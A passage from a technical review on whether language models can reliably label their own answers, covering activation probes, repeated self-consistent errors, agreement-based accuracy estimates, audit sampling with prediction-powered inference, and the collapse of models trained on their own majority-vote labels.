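| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Judgement direction: AUROC for self-judgement | Truth direction: AUROC for truth | True-label probe: AUROC for self-judgement |
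|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | mathematics → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | mathematics → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
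| OLMo-3-7B | films → mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

The judgement direction predicted self-judgement better than chance in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The truth direction predicted truth worse than chance in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. An AUROC of 0.222, for example, means that in 78% of pairs, the wrong answer the model accepted scored higher than the right answer it rejected.

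Even on new questions of the same kind, the truth direction beat chance only for Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics (0.693). The other seven scores were between 0.219 and 0.483. Lu also tried the directions on two multiple-choice tests without refitting them, and all 16 truth scores were below 0.5. In the eight transfer tests between mathematics and films, adjusting for answer length, the probability of the answer's text or differences between questions did not remove the gap between the two directions.

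### Why true labels do not solve the problem

The true-label probe also ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. This is partly because the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so right and wrong answers differ on average in how the model judges them as well as in truth.

In the example with two numbers, suppose the model accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The average activation is then (1, 1.6) for right answers and (−1, 0) for wrong ones. The probe is the difference between these averages, (2, 1.6). Even though every label is true, the probe gives a higher score to a wrong answer that the model accepts (+1.2) than to a right answer that the model rejects (−1.2).

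That can't be the whole explanation, because the truth direction should cancel out this imbalance. Acceptance may be a matter of degree. If a model accepts its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones, a comparison within the "accepted" column still reflects confidence as well as truth.

The truth direction does carry some information about truth. Lu compared answers to the same question across all four cells and found that the direction's scores rose with both truth and self-judgement, but the effect of self-judgement was two to four times as large. When the two conflict, the scores therefore usually follow self-judgement.

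Including conflict cases in a probe's training data can help if the activations contain the truth clearly enough. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a model that learned through rewards to give prescribed answers that are false in some contexts. Examples where the prescribed answer is true can't show whether a probe has learned the truth or the prescription. A probe trained on both kinds of context read the truth perfectly from the final layer. But that model's activations still distinguished true answers from the false ones it had learned to give, while a model that works from left to right may have nothing in its activations that marks 20 as wrong.

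Lu's evidence covers only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, with firm verdicts on both answers, so it can't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. It leaves out questions that a model gets wrong every time, where a blind spot would be most severe. The directions are linear and come from simple averages, so a nonlinear probe, or one trained for a particular task, might do better. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The results are correlations, which don't establish that the models use these directions to reach their verdicts.

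### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that a model keeps getting wrong. For each question, it takes the model's answer at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, and draws 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers are wrong and have the same meaning, the error is called *self-consistent*. Any other error is called inconsistent.

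One such error was naming aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but many web pages repeat the mistake. Another was calling the moon "new" when the earth is between it and the sun, which confuses a new moon with a full one. Tan and colleagues offer these explanations only as possibilities, since confirming them would require the models' full training data.

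Fifteen matching samples don't prove that the model would never answer differently. An answer with a probability of 0.9 appears 15 times in a row about 21% of the time. Some of these errors would therefore stop being unanimous with more samples, but a vote would still mark them correct.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Checking for agreement can therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models grow. Labels based on agreement don't necessarily become less accurate overall, because larger models also give more right answers.

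To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two kinds of test set, one where all the errors were self-consistent and one where all were inconsistent. Each had the same number of errors and right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
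| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was among the best methods for detecting inconsistent errors but fell to about chance or below for self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, and because correct answers sometimes vary across samples, they can even have higher entropy than the errors. P(True) and the probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because neither method measures agreement among samples.

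The probes still did much better than chance. Two differences in method could explain why this seems to conflict with Lu's results. First, Tan and colleagues compared errors with right answers in general, not only with those the model rejects, and a probe that partly follows the model's self-judgement can do well on that comparison. Second, their right and wrong answers belonged to different questions, so a probe could learn which questions are hard, whereas each of Lu's pairs came from a single question.

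These errors also differ between models. Qwen2.5-7B made 952 self-consistent errors on the science questions and 4,638 on the trivia questions. Five other models each repeated the same error just as consistently in 13–29% of the science cases and 5–14% of the trivia cases. The largest overlap, 28.7%, was with Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family. Because the overlap was low, Tan and colleagues added a second model's activations to the probe. In the remaining cases, the other model may have answered correctly, given a different wrong answer, or repeated the same error less consistently.

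### Certainty and consistency without truth

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained directly on correctness succeeded. Semantic entropy would have been a convenient substitute because it needs no answer key.

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy inherits the model's errors because they are already in its training target. Cho and colleagues drew five samples for each TruthfulQA question, and semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The two groups overlapped so much that entropy separated them with an AUROC of only 0.58, and a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would have the same AUROC. If a model gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 in every sample, the entropy is zero, and the probe learns to score that wrong answer the same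 as a right answer the model gives every time.

Probes can have systematic errors even when they estimate accuracy directly. Xi and colleagues estimated how often a model answers a question correctly both by averaging a probe's scores over ten sampled answers and by counting how many of the ten were right. The count, which requires an answer key, was clearly closer to the model's true accuracy. Averaging the probe's scores over more samples helped little, because most of the probe's error was bias rather than noise.

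Consistency can also mislead when a model checks its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models from five companies on 491 concepts, to see whether they apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they judge it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then tries to answer it. A consistency score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

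Mancoridis and Hitzig then measured how often each model repeated physician-confirmed mistakes from medical cases. More self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for accuracy on standard medical questions. In their regression, a self-consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This association comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict how vulnerable the model was to mistakes about it. The association was also much weaker without one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.

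A general tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of the result, since it would make a model look consistent and could also make it approve incomplete advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept, and that their data can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Still, the result is a reason not to count agreement between a model's checks and its answers in favor of using that model for self-checking.

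### When activations contain more than the answer does

Some studies do find information about correctness in a model's activations that its answers and stated confidence don't show. Cho and colleagues provide the clearest example. Their simplest detector uses the true labels to pick out a few relevant dimensions, then calculates the average activation of right answers and of wrong answers. It scores a new answer by which average it is closer to. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of P(True) for one model, Qwen2-7B.

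| Method | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | SciQ (science) | FEVER (factual claims) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the two averages | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

On three of the four sets, asking the model worked about as well as reading its activations. On the fourth, misconceptions, the model's verdicts were no better than chance, but its activations separated right from wrong answers well. The activation-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.78 with only 25 labelled answers and 0.87 with 100.

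But these are true labels from the same kind of question as the test. When Cho and colleagues fitted probes only on TruthfulQA and tested them on the other three sets, the average AUROC for each of eight models was between 0.39 and 0.66. Fitting on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models trained to follow instructions. So the labels provided information that the activations alone did not, about which difference between answers corresponds to truth on that kind of question.

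The answers also came from the datasets rather than from the model. In a separate check on CommonsenseQA, Cho and colleagues used answers that Qwen2-7B chose itself, and the AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.688. The lower figure is more relevant to self-labelling, where a model labels its own answers. A model may represent a misconception as false when someone else states it, but not when it gives the misconception as its own answer.

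For each of fifteen models, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) takes the half of the items with the most confident yes-or-no answers and compares a probe with the model's own confidence. Even in this half, error rates ranged from 12% on a set of simple factual statements to 39% on TruthfulQA. On the simple statements, one type of probe ranked the answers better than confidence did for all fifteen models, and another type did so for eleven. The paper limits its claim to cases where confident errors are common enough for a probe to add something.

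*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes on a model's activations could detect when it was working from corrupted input during a calculation, although its stated confidence did not reflect this. The confidence seemed to depend on whether the final output looked plausible, not on the steps behind it. However, a probe that could detect the corruption could not necessarily predict what the model would do next.

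Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, asked whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that other models' activations lack, which they call *privileged knowledge*. Their probes used the activations at the end of a question, before the model had written an answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared a probe on the model's own activations with probes on other models' activations.

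Across all questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over another model's for predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from how hard the question was for the other.

To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations had a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. They gave no advantage in mathematics, and on one set of school problems the other models' activations were better predictors.

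The factual advantage is real, but it is too small to give accurate labels. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the reported gains imply that the three smaller models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50–0.57 on the disputed factual questions. The advantage grew in the deeper layers, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model has retrieved a particular fact from memory. Mathematical difficulty seems to depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

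Much of what the probes detect on factual questions may be familiarity. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and found that probes kept 54–75% of their above-chance performance. A model can be familiar with a name and still associate the wrong fact with it. They cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves a false association as when it retrieves a true one. In that case, a probe that detects successful recall will also mark the false answer as correct.

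## Measuring the error of self-labels with a small checked sample

Tan and colleagues had an answer key, so they could count the errors that models repeat. Without one, a researcher can estimate how many self-labels are wrong either from the labels alone or by checking a small sample of answers. Using the labels alone takes no extra work, but it requires an assumption that repeated verdicts from one model usually violate.

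### What agreement can reveal without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate observers' error rates in patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. The method starts with a guess at the true answers and calculates how often each observer would be wrong if the guess were right. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps.

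A simpler calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose labellers $i$ and $j$ mark answers as correct or incorrect. Their error rates are $e_i$ and $e_j$, and they are both wrong on a share $e_{ij}$ of the answers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}.$$

If their errors are independent, $e_{ij} = e_i e_j$ and the equation becomes $2a_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j)$. Two labellers give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three labellers give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for labeller 1 is

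$$(1 - 2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}.$$

For example, if labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) used agreement to estimate accuracy to within a few per cent on two real datasets.

The same agreement rates also fit error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, so the calculation has to assume that the labellers are mostly right. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) compares this ambiguity to swapping the definitions of the digits 0 and 1, which no amount of unlabelled data could reveal. The paper shows that three sources of evidence are enough to estimate a model's error if they are informative and, given the true answer, independent of one another. Without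 any assumptions, the error can't be estimated, because the true answers could be anything.

### Three labellers with the same mistake

Now suppose the three labels come from asking one model three times whether each answer is correct. On 80% of the answers, each label has a 95% chance of being right. The other 20% are in the model's blind spot, where each label has a 5% chance of being right.

Two verdicts on the same answer agree with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, both inside and outside the blind spot. The formula therefore gives an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 23\%$. As with majority votes, asking for more verdicts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this gap.

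Steinhardt and Liang describe an extension for cases like this that requires the labellers to be independent only within each type of question. Each labeller's output must then contain enough information to tell the types apart, but a label of "correct" alone doesn't show whether a question falls in the blind spot.

Agreement can still match accuracy if the errors overlap by the right amount, but measuring the overlap requires ground truth. According to *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021), with two possible labels, a model's agreement with a checker equals the model's accuracy if exactly half of the checker's errors fall on items the model also gets wrong. If all of them do, agreement overstates accuracy by the checker's whole error rate.

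Contradictions between labels, which ICM penalises, are firmer evidence than agreement, because at least one of the contradicting labels must be wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combine agreement rates with logical rules that detect contradictions. However, counting contradictions gives only a minimum number of errors, and a model that consistently applies a false rule, such as never carrying in addition, may produce no contradictions.

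*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids assumptions about dependence by keeping every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their answers. If three judges always agree, these evaluations range from all three being right every time to all three being wrong every time.

Using different models as labellers reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. If $k$ labellers' errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the group provides about as much information as

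$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent labellers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

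As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.21 would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Using more accurate judges may not help either, because Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies. They recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

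### Drawing and weighting the checked sample

A small audit sample avoids the need for assumptions about how errors are related. The procedure has five steps:

1. Label all the answers, and record how strongly the samples agreed on each one.
2. Split the answers into groups by self-label and agreement level, such as "accepted unanimously", "accepted by a majority" and "rejected".
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
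4. Check the sampled answers against ground truth. A human checker should not see the self-labels, which could influence the result.
5. Multiply the share of right answers in each group's sample by that group's share of all answers, and add up the results.

The weights in the last step matter because the sample may contain a larger share of some groups than the full dataset does.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 of its own answers, marking 8,000 as correct and 2,000 as incorrect. The example uses only these two groups to keep it simple.

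| Self-label | Answers | Checked | Right among those checked | Estimated right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,000 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 6,800 |
| Incorrect | 2,000 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | | 7,200 |

The estimated accuracy is 72%, whereas counting the self-labels would have given 80%. An unweighted count of the checked answers would have given 63% (190 of 300), because a third of the checks went to answers labelled incorrect, which make up only a fifth of all answers.

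If group $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of all answers, and a share $p_h$ of its $n_h$ checked answers are right, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}} = \sqrt{0.8^2 \cdot \frac{0.85 \cdot 0.15}{200} + 0.2^2 \cdot \frac{0.2 \cdot 0.8}{100}} = 0.022.$$

The audit's standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Checking 300 answers drawn at random from the full set, without using the self-labels, would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 300}$, or 2.6 points. Matching the audit's precision without the self-labels would take about 430 checks, so using them saved about 130 checks.

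The audit also measures errors in the labels. An estimated 1,200 wrong answers are labelled "correct" and 400 right answers are labelled "incorrect", so label accuracy is 84%.

### Correcting the self-labels with prediction-powered inference

If the checked answers come from one random sample of the whole dataset, the self-labels can still make the estimate more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few true measurements with many machine predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are.

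For accuracy, the method averages the self-labels on the unchecked answers, then corrects that average by the mean error found in the sample. Let $\tilde{s}$ be an answer's self-label and $s$ its true correctness, each 0 or 1. With $N$ unchecked and $n$ checked answers, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} \tilde{s}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

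Suppose we check 300 answers drawn at random from the same 10,000. The model accepted 240 of them, of which 36 are wrong, and rejected 60, of which 12 are right. The self-labels average 0.80 and the correction is $(12 - 36)/300 = -0.08$, so the estimate is again 72%, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that this estimate can be less precise than one from the checked answers alone when the predictions are poor. Mixing the two estimates addresses this, with the corrected one given a weight $\lambda$ that depends on how closely the self-labels follow the truth. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error to 2.1 points. If the self-labels are unrelated to the truth, the best weight is 0, which leaves only the estimate from the checked answers.

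### How many checks the self-labels can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an upper limit on the saving. If the self-labels make $n$ checks as informative as $\tau n$ checks without them, then

$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between self-labels and ground truth. The theorem applies when labels and ground truth each have two values and the checked and unchecked answers are independent random draws from the same source. It covers every unbiased estimator that uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. Additional unchecked answers cannot raise the limit.

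A second theorem shows that if label accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the accuracy of the model being evaluated, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and $\tau$ is at most 2, so the self-labels can replace at most half of the checks.

The example's label accuracy of 84% is higher than the model's accuracy of 72%, so it doesn't meet this condition. For label accuracy to be no higher than model accuracy, at least half of the answers marked "incorrect" must be right. Marking every answer "correct" would then produce labels at least as accurate. In the example, only 20% of the rejected answers are right, so the rejections are informative.

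The factor-of-two theorem therefore sets no limit here, but the more general one does. The correlation is 0.58, so $\tau$ cannot exceed 1.50. The audit reached 1.42, falling short mainly because it checked more rejected answers than their number justified. The most efficient split, about 234 checks on accepted answers and 66 on rejected ones, would reach 1.51. That is slightly above the limit, which assumes random draws from the whole dataset rather than separate samples from each group.

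Labels must be very accurate to greatly reduce the number of checks needed. For a model that answers correctly 72% of the time, the labels would have to be about 98% accurate to cut the number of checks to a tenth, if the wrong labels were evenly divided between false acceptances and false rejections.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and found that it was below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped somewhat, but the factor remained below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated. They note that larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

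Labels can be mostly accurate and still not reduce the number of human checks needed. In *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a judge marked all of about 100 claims about books as true. Most such claims probably were true, since a second judge accepted 87–95% of them in the full dataset, depending on which model had written them. The first judge's labels would therefore have looked accurate, but their agreement with human labels was no better than chance. Labels that are the same for every claim don't help distinguish true claims from false ones, so they cannot replace any human checks.

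### Why unanimous answers need their own sample

Unanimous answers need a separate sample because a vote cannot detect the wrong ones among them. If they share a sample with less certain answers, the audit may show that 85% of accepted answers are right without showing whether the unanimous ones are right more often.

Suppose someone checks 100 unanimous answers and finds no errors. The standard error formula then gives zero, which is too optimistic. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in 100 checks is $(1-e)^{100}$. This chance is still 5% when $e$ is 2.95%, so the result is compatible with an error rate near 3%, or about 150 wrong labels among 5,000 unanimous answers.

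As a rule of thumb, if $n$ checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free checks.

Those errors may all be of one type. If 1% of the unanimous answers fall in a blind spot and are all wrong, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of missing every one. Sampling each type of question separately makes such a blind spot much easier to find, but only if the auditor has made that type a separate group.

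### How ProofVerifier combines unanimity with human checks

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, combined separate samples with a unanimity rule to label mathematical proofs for training a proof checker. DeepSeek-R1 gave three verdicts on each proof, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash gave one each. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed.

They then divided the proofs into slices, each with one source of problems, one model writing the proofs and one method, such as proving a statement from scratch or filling in missing steps. Proofs made in the same way tend to have similar errors, so a small sample can show whether the judges are reliable on that slice.

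People checked a pilot sample from each slice in up to three rounds. The judges' unanimous verdicts had to match the human verdicts in 75% of cases in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. If a slice failed any round, Yang and colleagues discarded the whole slice. If it passed all three, they generated the remaining proofs and used the unanimous verdicts as labels without checking each one.

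Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. In the 12 that failed, the three model judges' unanimous verdicts matched the human ones only 50–87% of the time. In one of those slices, people rejected only about four of the 13 proofs that the judges had unanimously called wrong.

The 94.3% is probably somewhat too high, because the same checks decided which slices passed. The samples were also small. Yang and colleagues calculate, with 90% confidence, that a slice that barely passes with 30 checks has a true agreement rate above 79.1%. But some accepted slices are listed with fewer than 30 checked proofs.

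High overall agreement can also hide errors in the rarer label. In one accepted slice, the judges labelled 21 of the checked proofs correct and one incorrect, but all 22 were correct. Agreement was 95%, even though the only "incorrect" label checked was wrong. The training set includes 75 proofs from that slice labelled "incorrect". Sampling the two labels separately would have shown how little the audit could establish about those 75.

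The human checks took less than 100 hours. Yang and colleagues estimate that checking all 20,904 training proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours, more than twelve times as long. But only 15,076 of the labels came from this procedure. Most of the others belonged to reference solutions, students' work and deliberately bad proofs. Checking only the 15,076 proofs labelled by the procedure would take about 750 hours at the optimistic rate of 50 hours per thousand proofs, or about 1,500 at the rate Yang and colleagues measured in practice, so the procedure reduced checking time by a factor of about seven to fifteen.

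This is much more than the factor of two, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. Dorner and colleagues ask how many checks it takes to estimate accuracy with a given precision, whereas Yang and colleagues needed a label for every proof and accepted that some would be wrong. At 94.3% agreement, about 860 of the 15,076 labels would differ from a human verdict.

The labels were still good enough to train on. The largest proof checker, with 32 billion parameters, reached 82.4% accuracy on a human-labelled test set, up from 72.5% before training. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had helped label its training data, scored about 75%.

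### When an old audit stops being valid

A slice's pilot sample is useful only if the proofs generated later resemble it. The same condition applies to any attempt to reuse an audit. In the example with 10,000 answers, the model accepted 94.4% of its right answers (6,800 of 7,200) and 42.9% of its wrong ones (1,200 of 2,800). If those two rates still hold for a new batch, its accuracy can be estimated without further checks:

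$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - 0.429}{0.944 - 0.429}.$$

If the model accepts 70% of the new answers, for example, the estimated accuracy is 53%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in its estimates and lets them differ between parts of the data.

If the new batch contains more questions from a blind spot, the model will accept a larger share of its wrong answers, and the formula will overestimate accuracy. Training on the labels can have the same effect, because it changes both the answers and the verdicts. Each new version of the model therefore needs a fresh audit sample.

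## What happens when a model is trained on its own labels

When a model trains on its own labels, a wrong answer that starts with a small lead can gain more ground in each round.

### How one update changes the odds

He and colleagues work this out for the majority-vote reward, which is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. They start from a standard training objective, in which the model $\pi$ should earn as much reward $r$ as possible without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

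$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is 0 if they are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. The solution to this problem is well known:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

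where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Before rescaling, the formula multiplies the probability of every text that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves all other texts alone. If the majority answer had a total probability of $p$, it now has

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

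A full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Nothing in the formula depends on whether that answer is right.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, so the factor is 2.72, and the model's most probable answer to a question is wrong but only slightly more probable than the right one.

| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
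| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer gets a reward of 0, like every other losing answer. If the right answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, that five-point lead would have been enough for the right answer to end at 93%.

### Testing the convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that repeating such updates drives the majority answer's probability, $p$, to 1. The theorem in their main text assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the remaining gap, $1-p$, shrinks geometrically at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 1$, each step would leave about 37% of the gap.

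A rising probability is not enough to give this result. It could go from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on, rising for ever without passing 50%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every real update covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance a full step would cover. That is enough for the probability to reach 1. If each update covers exactly that fraction, the share of the gap left after each step approaches

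$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}).$$

This equals the stated rate only if $\eta = 1$, meaning every update is a full step. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, about 94% of the gap remains after each step, and halving it takes about eleven steps. Even with full steps, the rate holds only near the end. In the table, the first step leaves 59% of the gap present at its start, and the third leaves 41%.

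The derivation also depends on the choice of reference model. He and colleagues measure the distance from the model as it was just before each step, so the reference changes during training. If the reference stayed at the original model, the wrong answer in the example would rise to 64% and stop there. By default, He and colleagues train with no KL penalty. When they added one, they set $\beta$ to 0.005, which makes the factor $e^{200}$ and raises that limit to practically 100%. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

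With these corrections, the theorem describes training on a single question well. He and colleagues trained a model on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. On each problem, the same answer led throughout, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% at the first step to 98.5–99.8% at the fiftieth. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar, earlier proposition that a majority reward drives the probability of the most probable answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

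But the theorem treats each question as if a separate model were trained on it. In that case, final accuracy would equal the accuracy of the original model's majority vote, because accuracy would go to 100% on every question where the majority answer was right and to 0% on every other question. For most models, that would be an improvement over single answers. In real training runs, accuracy first rises above this level and then falls far below it.

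### Rise and fall on a large set of problems

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model answered each problem eight times, and its most common answer became the label. A second run used true labels. At first, the self-labelled run matched or outperformed the second on three sets of competition problems. Then its majority reward kept rising while its reward accuracy and competition scores fell.

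They varied the temperature, the number of samples, the KL penalty and the number of problems per update, and nearly every setting ended in decline. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar sharp decline for three Qwen models trained by majority vote on another set of problems.

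Drawing more samples per problem made the model collapse sooner. With 32 answers per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, but with eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A vote over more samples picks the model's most common answer more reliably, so training pushes the model toward that answer more consistently. With fewer samples, the vote sometimes rewards a different answer, which slows the sharpening.

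Updating on stale labels was even worse. When He and colleagues split each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. The rewards for the last of these updates came from votes by an earlier version of the model.

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, tuning the settings for each. Three of the four led to the short or repetitive answers described earlier. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, and neither led to collapse within one pass through the data. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so a model can't raise its reward just by padding or cutting the text. Self-certainty was hardly affected by the number of samples or the size of the updates, but it improved the model less.

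The starting model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. Another 1.5B model, already trained on worked reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% for the whole run. Larger models were not safer, since Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B. These experiments show that tuning the settings mostly changes when the collapse happens, but they can't establish the claim by He et al. that it is inevitable.

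### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. After each pass they checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token.

That answer changed between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it had started with. The result seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually right. On the two problems that improved, the model's first choice was wrong, but its most confident sample was mostly right, so training moved it towards the right answer.

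This fits the theorem, but it makes the early gains on larger sets harder to explain. On one set of competition problems, a majority vote of 1,024 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model was right 50.8% of the time. After the model was trained on its own votes, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. Moving its answers to each problem towards the original majority answer could not have raised accuracy that far, so training on some problems must have improved the answers to others.

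### One answer for every question

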